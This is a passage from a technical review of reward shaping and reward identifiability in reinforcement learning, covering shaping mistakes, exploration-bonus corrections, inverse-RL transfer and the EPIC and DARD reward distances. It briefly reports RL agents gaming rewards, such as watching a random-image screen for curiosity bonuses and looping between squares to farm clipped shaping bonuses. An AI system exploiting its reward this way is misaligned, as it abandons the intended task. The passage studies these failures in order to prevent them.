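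Giving each bonus only once prevents the build-up but can still change preferences. Suppose one route is worth 1, and another, on which the agent picks up a key, is worth 0. A single bonus of 2 for picking up the key makes the second route better than the first. To avoid this, the designer can assign a potential of 2 to every state in which the agent holds the key. The agent still gets the bonus when it picks up the key, but loses it when the episode ends.

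### Subtracting a baseline from each state

To centre the rewards in each state on zero, a designer might subtract Φ(s) without adding the matching γΦ(s′). In the two-state world, subtracting 2 from every reward earned in A turns (0, 1, 0, 0) into (−2, −1, 0, 0).

| Behaviour from A | Original return | After subtracting 2 in A | With the matching term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in A | 0 | −4 | −2 |
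| Go to B and stay | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Alternate | 4/3 | −4/3 | −2/3 |

Going to B and staying there is now the best behaviour, because it incurs the penalty for being in A only once, whereas alternating incurs it at every other step. The matching term adds γ × 2 = 1 to every transition into A, which offsets the penalty that follows on the next step. This gives the shaped reward (−1, −1, 1, 0) from earlier sections, and alternating is best again.

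*Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) claims in an appendix to prove that a bonus depending only on the state never changes the optimal policy. A bonus of −2 in A and 0 in B is a counterexample, as the table shows. The attempted proof splits the return into the task reward and the bonus, then concludes that the bonus makes no difference. But the total bonus depends on the policy, which determines how often the agent visits each state.

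Subtraction alone is safe when the agent's actions cannot affect which states it visits, because it then changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. The simplest case is an episode with a single decision, such as a chatbot's response to one prompt when the whole response counts as one action.

Many algorithms also subtract a baseline from their estimate of the return when they update a policy. This reduces the noise in the update but leaves the reward unchanged. The average update also stays the same, because the baseline multiplies a quantity that averages to zero over the policy's own actions.

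### The wrong discount

A natural way to reward progress is to pay the agent Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the plain increase in potential. If the agent discounts later rewards, this expression is not potential shaping. It splits into two parts,

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets does not change preferences. The rest is a bonus that the agent receives when it enters a state with a high potential, and again at every step it stays there.

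In the two-state world, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2. Adding the undiscounted increase in Φ turns the original reward into (0, 3, −2, 0), which gives 1 more for each arrival in B than correctly discounted shaping does. Alternating now has return 8/3, while going to B and staying there has return 3. With the correct discount, the shaped reward is (0, 2, −2, −1), and the two returns are 4/3 and 1, the same as before shaping.

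More generally, computing the shaping term with a discount δ while the agent uses γ leaves a bonus of (δ − γ)Φ(s′). This can happen when one team normalises a reward and another later trains with it at a different discount. Storing the potential separately from the reward and recomputing the shaping term whenever the discount changes avoids the problem. Grześ points out that shaping without the γ can still be safe for particular transition probabilities, for example if every action in every state has the same expected shaping reward. That safety is not guaranteed to carry over to other environments. Wang and colleagues note that the rewards their language model wrote do not enforce the discount correction.

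The correct shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), can look like a mistake. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* splits it into progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a second part, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). When the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the second part gives the agent a small reward at every step, even for standing still, and the reward grows with distance from the goal. Summed without discounting, these rewards come to 3.24 for an agent that spends all 324 steps at its starting distance, compared with about 0.1 for a successful episode of 20 steps.

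Removing the second part because of such totals would bring back the discount error, here as a penalty on distance. With the second part kept, the discounted total telescopes, so waiting brings no advantage apart from the small remainder at the time limit. Some agents in the experiments got stuck in loops and never learned the task. Shifting the potential so that standing still was slightly penalised did not fix this, so the second part alone cannot explain the failure.

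### Curved scales and clipping

A curved function such as a square root can change the order of average returns, even though it keeps single returns in order. Multiplying by a positive number preserves both orders. For example, an even chance of 0 or 3 averages 1.5, which is better than a sure return of 1. After taking square roots, the gamble averages √3/2, or about 0.87, while the sure return is still 1, so the sure return is now better.

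Every curved rescaling reverses some choice between a sure return and a gamble. If an increasing function f is curved, there are returns x < y < z, and probabilities for x and z that make their average exactly y, such that f(y) differs from the average of f(x) and f(z) under the same probabilities. If f(y) is higher, the sure return y and the gamble between x and z are equally good on the original scale, but the sure return is better on the new one. Making z very slightly more likely then makes the gamble better on the original scale, while the sure return stays better on the new one. If f(y) is lower, making z slightly less likely makes the sure return better on the original scale, while the gamble stays better on the new one. Only straight-line rescalings, which multiply returns by a positive number and add a constant, avoid all such reversals, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern result implies.

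In a deterministic world, an increasing, nonlinear rescaling of the whole return doesn't change which trajectory is best, but rescaling each reward separately can. For example, without discounting, rewards of 3 and then 0 give a higher return than rewards of 1 and then 1 (3 versus 2). If the designer clips every reward at 1, the second trajectory has the higher return (2 versus 1).

The effect of clipping also depends on which of several equivalent rewards the designer starts with. Limiting rewards to the range from −1 to 1 leaves (0, 1, 0, 0) unchanged, but it turns the equivalent reward (0, 2, −2, −1) into (0, 1, −1, −1), under which going to B and staying there is no better than never leaving A.

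The most damaging version clips the shaping term so that the agent gets a bonus for progress but no penalty for moving back. The rises and falls in potential cancel around any loop, so removing the falls leaves a positive total equal to half the sum of the absolute changes. In the grid world of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, an agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring squares can collect a discounted total of about 2.0, similar to what it gets for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

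A designer can safely shrink large rewards by dividing all of them by the same positive number. The divisor should stay fixed during an episode, because otherwise the weight of later rewards relative to earlier ones changes. Even with a fixed divisor, rescaling changes the weight of the rewards relative to any fixed-size penalty in the training objective. Squashing is also safe if the designer applies it to the potential instead of the reward, since any bounded function on states can serve as a potential. Müller and Kudenko use an S-shaped function to keep their potential between 0 and 0.9, but applying that function to the task reward would change preferences.

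### Bonuses for exploration

When rewards are rare, engineers often add intrinsic motivation, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states or for observations that the agent's model failed to predict. The bonus usually depends on the whole history of training, so it is not a fixed function of a transition. It can also replace the task as the agent's main source of reward. In one experiment, researchers placed a screen showing random images in a simulated maze, and an agent rewarded for unpredictable observations stopped to watch it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a similar case in which the bonus for an observation shrinks as the agent sees it more often. Over a long enough period, the agent still earns more bonus by keeping a changing display switched on than by making an inspection that would reveal something about the world.

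*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that gives the agent its bonuses as usual, then deducts them all on the last step of the episode. Each deduction is the bonus multiplied by 1/γ for every step since the agent received it, where γ is the discount factor. For example, with γ = 1/2 and bonuses of 1 on the first two of three steps, the deduction on the last step is 4 + 2 = 6. Discounted to the start, this is 6/4 = 1.5, the same as the two bonuses (1 + 1/2). The discounted bonuses and deductions cancel in every episode, so every policy's expected return from the start stays the same.

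The guarantee extends to decisions in the middle of an episode if a bonus never depends on actions the agent takes later. This holds for most exploration bonuses but not for empowerment, which rewards states according to how much the agent's future actions can achieve from them. A more general version, generalised reward matching, can deduct bonuses sooner, as long as it deducts each one exactly once and never in advance. Deducting each bonus one step later, for instance, is potential shaping with the latest bonus divided by γ as the potential.

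Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define the potential on everything the agent has experienced since training began. One such potential is the number of different states it has visited so far. The agent gains from each new state, but a finite world eventually runs out of them. The resulting guarantee, which Bahrpeyma describes as eventual, applies if the potential never decreases and stays below a fixed limit. From some point in training onwards, the best policy for the shaped reward then comes arbitrarily close to the best return on the real task. Lidayan and colleagues also prove that shaping of this form never changes which algorithm is best in meta-learning, where the aim is to train a learning algorithm that does well across many environments.

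The third approach, from *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025), keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses and does not try to make the bonuses cancel. If an action is worse than the current policy on task reward alone but the bonus would make it look good, the method lowers the bonus just enough to prevent this. It raises the bonus if the bonus would make a good action look bad. Total bonuses can still differ between policies, so the ranking of suboptimal policies may change.

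| Correction | Main assumptions | Guarantee proved |
|---|---|---|
| Taking bonuses back, at the end or sooner | Episodes end; bonuses do not depend on later actions | Same optimal policies |
| Potential on the training history | Potential is bounded and never decreases | Nearly optimal return, eventually |
| Adjusting bonuses with value estimates | Accurate estimates; training settles on a policy that no change to one action in one state would clearly improve | Same optimal policies |

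The corrections that deduct bonuses worked in small grid worlds but did badly in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and very rare rewards. When all the bonuses were deducted at the end of the episode, the agent never earned any task reward. With a discount of 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction of about 23,000 at the end, and such penalties stopped the agent from learning. Deducting each bonus after one step did better but still scored below the uncorrected bonus.

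An older method gradually reduces the bonus to zero, so that only the task reward remains. It did well at first, then got worse as the bonus approached zero halfway through training. The adjustments based on value estimates worked better than all of these. The best version introduced the adjustments gradually, because the estimates are poor early in training. It also beat the uncorrected bonus over 20 runs each (p = 0.038). These results come from one game, and the proof does not cover the errors in the early estimates.

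Müller and Kudenko learn the potential, and each time they update it, they recompute the shaping reward of every stored transition. Bahrpeyma notes that this is ordinary shaping at every moment, because both parts of the shaping term use the same potential. The optimal policies stay fixed, but the values the network is learning change with each update, and the theory does not cover how well it learns under those changes.

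### A checklist

Before using a normalised reward, a designer can check six things:

- **Horizon.** A constant per step is safe only if trajectories never end or all last equally long. Otherwise the last step needs a correction.
- **Terminal states.** The potential should be zero wherever the task really ends, and keep its usual value where the software merely interrupts it and estimates the rest.
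- **Discount.** The shaping term must use the same γ as the return.
- **Boundedness.** In endless tasks with infinitely many states or a changing potential, the potential must stay within fixed limits.
- **Linearity.** Apart from shaping, the only safe general change is to multiply all rewards by the same positive number.
- **Sense of "the same preferences".** Correct shaping preserves all four senses for whole trajectories with a common start. Rescaling by a positive number preserves all of them except predicted choice probabilities. A correction based on value estimates promises only the same optimal policies.

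## What changes when the dynamics are known, and when they later change

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can treat more rewards as equivalent than one who does not. Under fixed dynamics, two rewards rank policies the same way exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and next-state redistribution. Redistribution changes the rewards for different next states but keeps each action's average reward the same. Suppose an action called "try" succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure is then equivalent to a reward of 1/2 for either outcome. Rewards for impossible outcomes can take any value, because they don't affect the average.

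A geometric picture of policies shows why no other changes preserve the ordering.

### Policies as points in space

A policy's occupancy vector gives the expected discounted number of times the policy makes each transition, where a transition made after t steps counts as γᵗ. The policy's expected return is the dot product of this vector with the reward vector. In the two-state world, starting from A, the vectors are as follows.

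| Policy | AA | AB | BA | BB | Return for (0, 1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to B and stay | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternate | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/3 |

Policies that choose at random lie in between, and together they fill the triangle with these three corners.

At every state, the sum of an occupancy vector's outgoing entries minus γ times the sum of its incoming entries equals the probability of starting there. When all weights equal 1, this quantity is the divergence. All occupancy vectors therefore have the same divergence, so the difference between any two of them is divergence-free. This difference is perpendicular to every shaping term, so shaping cannot change the gap between two policies' returns. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024)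 uses the same approach for rewards that depend only on the state and the action.

Redistribution is perpendicular to every occupancy vector. Whenever a policy takes an action, the outcomes occur in proportion to their probabilities, so only the average reward over those outcomes affects the dot product.

With n states and m actions, the space of reward functions has n²m dimensions, one for each combination of state, action and next state.

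| | Dimensions | Two-state world |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards | n²m | 8 |
| Next-state redistribution | nm(n − 1) | 4 |
| Potential shaping | n | 2 |
| What remains | n(m − 1) | 2 |

The four redistribution dimensions in the two-state world are rewards for impossible transitions, such as choosing "stay" in A and landing in B, so the example can leave them out and list only four numbers.

The only term that is both a shaping term and a redistribution is zero. If a shaping term were also a redistribution, its average over the next states would be zero for every action, so Φ(s) would equal γ times the average of Φ over those states. The largest absolute value of Φ would then be at most γ times itself, which is possible only if Φ is zero everywhere.

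Suppose two rewards rank all policies alike. If we multiply one by a suitable positive number, the gap in return between any two policies becomes the same under both. The difference between the rewards is then perpendicular to every difference between occupancy vectors. If the agent can reach every state, those differences span n(m − 1) dimensions, so the rewards perpendicular to them form a space of nm(n − 1) + n dimensions. Redistribution and shaping together have exactly that many dimensions, so they account for all such rewards. In the two-state world, removing redistribution and shaping leaves a plane. Positive scaling changes only the length of a vector in that plane, so each possible policy ordering corresponds to an angle, except the one in which all policies are equally good.

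### Removing redistribution as well

The divergence-free rule removes only the shaping part of a reward. The two coin-toss rewards from earlier (1 for landing in B, or 1/2 either way) rank policies the same way, but their difference is not a shaping term, so they have different divergence-free representatives.

To remove redistribution too, replace each reward by its average r(s, a) over the next states, and average the shaping terms in the same way. The potential should then make

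Σ [r(s, a) − γE[Φ(s′)] + Φ(s)]²

as small as possible, where the sum runs over states and actions. What is left in the brackets is the new representative. For both coin-toss rewards it is about (−0.39, 0.32, 0.20, −0.09) for the four ordinary moves and −0.03 for the toss. Averaging the reward and then applying the original rule would not work in general, because the average of a shaping term is usually not itself a shaping term on individual transitions. *STARC* removes both freedoms at once by subtracting the part of the reward that lies in their combined subspace.

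The enlarged rule needs the transition probabilities, and it treats the two coin-toss rewards as the same, although a person comparing trajectories could tell them apart. It suits a designer who cares only about ranking policies and expects the dynamics not to change.

### What different kinds of data determine

The same freedoms limit what researchers can learn about a reward from data. For each kind of data, Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward would go undetected even with an unlimited amount.

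| Data | Undetectable changes |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy, including every optimal action | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A noisily rational policy, with known noise | Shaping and redistribution |
| Error-free ranking of whole trajectories | Shaping, positive scaling and sometimes more |
| Ranking of lotteries over trajectories | Shaping and positive scaling |
| Choice probabilities for whole trajectories | Shaping |
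| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with potential zero at the starting states |
| Choice probabilities for fragments of any length | None |

In the rows on ranking and choice, people may compare trajectories that start in different states, so the potential must be the same at all starting states. Whole trajectories also give no information about transitions the agent can never reach, and fragments give none about impossible transitions.

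Optimal behaviour reveals less about the reward than most of the other sources in the table. In the two-state world, with the rewards for moving from A and from B kept at 1 and 0, alternating is the only optimal policy whenever the reward for staying is less than 2/3 in A and less than 1/3 in B. An observer who sees only optimal behaviour learns nothing about the rewards for staying beyond these upper limits.

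Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two returns are. Error-free comparisons give only the order, so they can't distinguish three trajectories with returns of 0, 1 and 4/3 from three with returns of 0, 0.1 and 4/3. Yet the two cases can call for different choices between the middle trajectory and a gamble on the other two. The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

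The row on noisily rational policies covers the Boltzmann-rational agent and the maximum-entropy agent, which receives a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the maximum-entropy agent makes the same choices as the economists' agent with Gumbel-distributed random payoffs, once the units match. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, the behaviour of either the Boltzmann-rational or the maximum-entropy agent is enough to recover the correct policy ordering, as long as the agent follows the model and the dynamics stay the same.

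### Identification up to a state potential

Economists had a version of this result two decades earlier. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who proved it for dynamic discrete choice, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), who proved it for maximum-entropy agents. Both considered rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Two such rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when

r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

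for some bounded potential Φ. (The signs are the reverse of the usual shaping term, which makes no difference because Φ can be negative.)

One direction holds because shaping shifts all action values in a state equally. The other follows from the formula for the agent's choices. Let V(s) be the agent's value of a state, including its entropy bonus. In units where the noise has scale 1, the logarithm of the probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q(s, a) is r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Therefore

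r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

If two rewards produce the same policy π, the logarithms cancel when we subtract one equation from the other, so the rewards differ by shaping with V₁ − V₂. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces over a fixed number of steps. In that setting, the potential can change with time, and the reward can also take any value wherever the agent has no chance of going.

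Skalse and Abate point out that redistribution does not show up in rewards of this form, because there is nothing to redistribute when a reward does not depend on the next state.

These results also assume that the agent discounts exponentially, with a known γ. Experiments suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, where a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person who gets a reward of −1 for joining a gym, −16 for exercising and 30 for the later benefit. With k = 1, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of such agents does not generally determine enough about the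 reward to find the correct optimal policy, even in the environment where the researcher observed them.

### When the dynamics change

Suppose an agent can choose "try", which succeeds half the time, or an alternative that always gives a reward of 0.6, and the choice has no later consequences. A reward of 1 for each success and a reward of 0.5 for each attempt both give "try" an expected reward of 0.5, so the alternative is better. If improved equipment later makes success certain, the expected reward of "try" rises to 1 under the first scheme, making it the better choice, but stays at 0.5 under the second, so the agent keeps choosing the alternative.

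Averaged shaping terms can cause the same kind of failure even when nothing is random. Suppose the rewards in the two-state world depend only on the state and the chosen action, and someone swaps the effects of the two actions, so that "stay" moves the agent and "move" keeps it in place. The original reward is 1 for choosing "move" in A. After the swap, an agent in A can choose "move" for ever and get a return of 2.

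The shaped reward (−1, −1, 1, 0), which was equivalent to the original before the change, gives −1 for either action in A, 1 for "move" in B and 0 for "stay" in B. Starting from A in the rewired world, the best policy under this reward is to choose "stay", which leads to B, and then "move" for ever. Its return is −1 + 1 = 0, compared with −2 for remaining in A. Under the original reward, the same policy has a return of 0, the lowest possible. The shaping term for "move" in A still contains the discounted potential of B, although the action no longer leads there.

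This does not happen if the designer stores a reward for each full transition and calculates the shaping term from the state the agent actually reaches. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* treats rewards related by such shaping as equivalent even when the dynamics change. A designer who has the correct reward for every transition can therefore use its divergence-free representative in a new environment with the same discount. The problem arises when the reward comes from data that show only averages.

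Skalse and colleagues prove that a redistribution of the true reward under the old dynamics can have any set of averages under the new dynamics, for the states and actions whose outcome probabilities have changed. This holds for any true reward and any old and new dynamics. In the "try" example, a reward of −10 for success and 11 for failure averages 1/2 while the odds are even, so behaviour in the old environment cannot rule it out. Once success is certain, it averages −10.

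The theorem allows rewards of any size, which matters when the change in the dynamics is small. If the chance of success rises only from 50% to 51%, an average reward of −10 requires rewards of about −525 for success and 525 for failure. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average can change by at most 0.01. Limiting the size of rewards therefore gives some protection against small changes, though not against large ones.

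Comparisons of whole trajectories avoid the problem in principle, because the person sees which outcome occurred. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, these comparisons determine the reward up to shaping on full transitions, and such shaping remains harmless under new dynamics with the same discount. The comparisons still give no information about transitions that become reachable only under the new dynamics.

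### Learning from several environments

Researchers who have only demonstrations can collect them under more than one set of dynamics. For rewards that depend on the state and action, demonstrations from one environment leave that environment's averaged shaping terms undetermined. Combining demonstrations from several environments leaves only the terms common to all of them undetermined, and these always include constant rewards. In the two-state world, demonstrations from a noisily rational agent before and after the rewiring together determine the reward up to a constant.

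*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Nikolov, Cevher and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for this. The test places the averaged shaping terms for two environments side by side in a matrix. The demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of the matrix is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. In the rewired example the rank is 3, as required. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that exact transfer to every possible set of dynamics requires this much information. Less can be enough for a particular new environment, and Nikolov and colleagues also give conditions for that case.

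Transfer sometimes works in only one direction. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grid worlds that have the same reward features but different layouts. A reward taught in the first also works in the second. Teaching in the second rules out fewer rewards, and some of those that remain fail in the first.

The rank test assumes perfect knowledge of the policy of the expert (the agent that researchers observe), so it can be misleading when the number of demonstrations is finite. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example with two states, one of which has reward 1. Actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second. The experts therefore behave almost randomly in both, and their behaviour fits the reward with its sign reversed nearly as well as the true one, yet the pair of environments passes the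 rank test. In a third environment, where the agent can decide whether to stay in the good state, the reversed reward encourages it to leave.

They replace the yes-or-no test with angles between the two spaces of averaged shaping terms. The smallest angle is always zero, because both spaces contain the constants. The second angle shows how much the environments differ in a useful way. If the learned reward makes both experts optimal to within an error ε, the loss in any new environment is at most

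ε / (c sin²(θ/2)),

where θ is the second angle and c depends on the problem. For the two-state world and its rewired version, θ is about 53 degrees. If the actions instead swap their effects only 10% of the time, θ is about 5 degrees and, for the same c, the bound is more than 100 times weaker. The bound is also pessimistic. For the usual entropy bonus, its constant grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), so it says more about which environments to choose than about how many demonstrations to collect.

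Experiments in a windy grid world agree with the theory. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The researchers then tested the learned reward with a south wind and with the actions relabelled. With stronger winds, the two training environments differed more and the learned reward transferred better.

With a single expert, the loss in a new environment depends on the largest angle between the old and new spaces. This angle is small when the transition probabilities have changed little, so the reward still works approximately in similar environments.

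Another approach restricts the form of the reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2017) trains a classifier to tell an expert's transitions from those of the current policy. The classifier's score includes the expression g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to match the true reward and h to account for the shaping. Kang proves that g is correct up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and training reaches an exact equilibrium. Without these conditions, the ambiguity can return.

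A reward that depends only on the state cannot express every preference. For example, no state-only reward is equivalent to (0, 1, 0, 0). A state-only reward has the same curl on the diamond formed by A–A–A and A–B–A as on the one formed by A–A–B and A–B–B, but the curls of (0, 1, 0, 0) are −1 and −1/2. Fixing the reward of an anchor action, by contrast, excludes no preferences within a single environment.

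### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Demonstrations are often hard to collect, even when the environment is easy to change. For example, a robotics laboratory can alter the weight of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the learning algorithm choose the dynamics for each new batch of demonstrations.

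The algorithm first cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how much small changes in the reward would change the expert's policy in each environment. An environment is worth visiting if the policy there is sensitive to some aspect of the reward that the earlier demonstrations left uncertain. Shaping does not change the policy, so the algorithm ignores shaping directions when it fits the reward.

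After n batches, the worst loss across the available environments is of order 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, whatever the number of environments. For other environments, the same bound holds with an added error that more demonstrations cannot remove. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is a maximum-entropy agent with a known noise level. If the expert departs from this model, the bound gains a term proportional to the expert's own loss. In experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods Villin and colleagues compared it with, and its first phase could be much shorter than the theory requires.

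### Transferring a normalised reward

When demonstrations come from only one environment, researchers can normalise the reward with one of the rules described earlier and then transfer it. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study the statistical side of this approach in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They fix the average reward under a reference policy, learn the reward from an expert in a source environment, and use it to find a policy for a target environment with different dynamics and possibly a different discount.

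The obvious method estimates the reward first and then treats it as known, so any error in fitting the source equations passes directly into the target problem. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which removes the leading effect of that error. Errors from estimating the transition probabilities remain. With unlimited data, the two methods give the same answer.

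They compared the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using "no treatment" as the anchor. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, the joint method reduced the mean squared error of the target state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The resulting policies differed much less in quality, with their average loss relative to the best policy falling only from 0.171 to 0.168.

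Neither method can correct a wrong normalisation. In the original two-state world, using "stay" as the anchor gives (0, 1, 0, 0) and using "move" gives (−2/3, 0, 0, −1/3), and both lead to the same behaviour. After the rewiring, an agent that starts in B should go to A under the first reward and collect a reward of 1 at every later step. Under the second, it should remain in B, where "move" has a reward of zero. Demonstrations from the original world cannot show which reward is right. Someone has to know which action really has a reward of zero, or observe the agent again after the change.

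## Measuring how far apart two rewards are

A developer who has learned a reward from data needs to know how close it is to the true one. The usual test is to train a policy on the learned reward and score its behaviour with the true reward. This takes a full training run, and a bad score could come from either the reward or the training. A good score can also hide errors in the learned reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who ranks three places and a learned reward that swaps the last two. The agent goes to the best place, but if that place becomes unreachable, it goes to the one the user likes least.

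Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work either. A reward and its double can be far apart although they order policies identically, and two very small rewards of opposite sign are close together although they order policies in opposite ways. The methods below therefore follow the same recipe:

1. Transform each reward so that potential shaping no longer matters, usually by choosing a representative of its equivalence class.
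2. Divide the result by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

This gives a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero for two different rewards but otherwise obeys the usual rules, including the triangle inequality. That inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to evaluate. If a proxy that is easier to evaluate is within 0.05 of the true reward, any learned reward's distance to the proxy is within 0.05 of its distance to the true reward.

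A distance between two rewards is useful only if it predicts regret, the return an agent loses under one reward by following a policy optimised for the other.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), averages the reward over randomly chosen transitions. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are drawn independently from fixed distributions, and let M be the average of m over all states. EPIC's representative is

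C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

Suppose the reward in the two-state world depends only on the current and next states, and both distributions are uniform. For the reward (0, 1, 0, 0), m is 1/2 at A and 0 at B, M is 1/4, and the representative is (−0.375, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125), the same reward that the zero-mean rule gave for the uniform policy. The formula is equivalent to shaping with the potential m(s) + γM/(1 − γ), which is the value of state s in an imaginary world where every action sends the agent to a random state. This matches the two-state world under a uniform policy, which lands in each state half the time. A large maze is different because an agent can move only to neighbouring squares.

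For the other two steps, EPIC uses the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two representatives over some distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. *STARC* proves that it equals half the ordinary distance between the representatives once they are scaled to length 1, provided the same distributions are used throughout.

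The original reward and the penalised reward (0, 1, 0, −2) have an EPIC distance of about 0.55. They share an optimal policy, but they rank the other policies differently.

Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that follows the optimal policy for a second reward Q instead of the one for R loses at most

16K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

in return under R, where D is the EPIC distance. The constant K measures coverage. At every time step, the chance that either optimal policy makes a given transition must be at most K times that transition's share of the coverage distribution. The bound applies to any dynamics that meet this condition, including those of environments the developer has not seen. It is very loose, however. For the original and penalised rewards, with equal coverage of the four transitions, it allows a loss of at least 35. No policy that starts in A can lose more than 4/3, and the actual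 loss is zero.

Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between rewards can give a matching lower bound on regret that holds in every environment. If every action leads to a random state, all policies have the same return and the regret is zero, however different the rewards are.

In a small grid world, EPIC gave a distance of 0.27 between two rewards. They have the same optimal policy when the agent moves reliably but different optimal policies when it can slip, so testing trained policies in the reliable version would have missed the difference. On a task where a point moves along a line, EPIC gave distances below 0.001 between equivalent rewards. A simpler method, which correlates the returns of whole episodes, gave a distance of 0.56 for one equivalent pair, because shaping changes returns differently for different starting states.

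The main experiment used a maze in which the researchers knew the true reward. They learned rewards by four methods, measured how far each was from the true reward, and trained new policies on each, both in the original maze and in a second maze with the wall moved. They also built a reward, Mirage, that matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The distances below use coverage from a policy that acts at random.

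| Reward | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons of trajectories | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial inverse RL, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial inverse RL, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

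Among the learned rewards, small distances went with good returns in both mazes. The method can fail, however, as it did with Mirage. Random exploration rarely reaches the misleading spot, so the distance was tiny although the trained policy was terrible. The distance was even smaller with transitions from an expert, who never goes there. Mixing expert and random behaviour raised it to 0.40.

### DARD

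EPIC draws states and next states independently, so its averages include transitions that no agent can make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. EPIC includes such transitions by design, because a transition that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. But a learned reward has had no training data on them, so the values it assigns them are arbitrary.

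Their method, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment instead. It transforms the reward to

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where A is a random action, S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. It then takes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does.

In a simulated robot-arm task, a reward learned by regression led to a return of 82, and one learned from comparisons led to a return of 33. DARD correctly placed the regression reward closer to the true reward (0.050 against 0.064), but EPIC placed it further away (0.182 against 0.165). In a second task, avoiding bouncing balls, policies trained on the regression reward did well, yet EPIC placed it 0.69 from the true reward, almost as far as an unrelated reward. DARD placed it at 0.03. This task exaggerates the problem because Wulfe and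 colleagues deliberately gave the learned rewards input features that behave badly on impossible transitions. Replacing the exact model of the environment with a learned one changed most distances very little.

DARD compares each transition with its neighbours, so it works poorly when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward, as with a smooth reward and very short time steps. The differences it measures are then mostly noise.

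Jenner and colleagues object that DARD still uses transitions outside the data and that its transformation changes a reward's shaping class. Both points are correct, as the fork from earlier sections shows. Its reward is 1 for going left and 0 for every other possible transition. The last term of DARD's formula pairs a state that follows s with a state that follows s′. For the move to the left, one such pair is an impossible jump from the right state to the left state. If the learned reward assigns 8 to that jump, then with γ = 1/2 and random actions, the transformed reward is −1.5 for going left and −0.5 for going right. The agent would now go right, a reversal that potential shaping could never cause.

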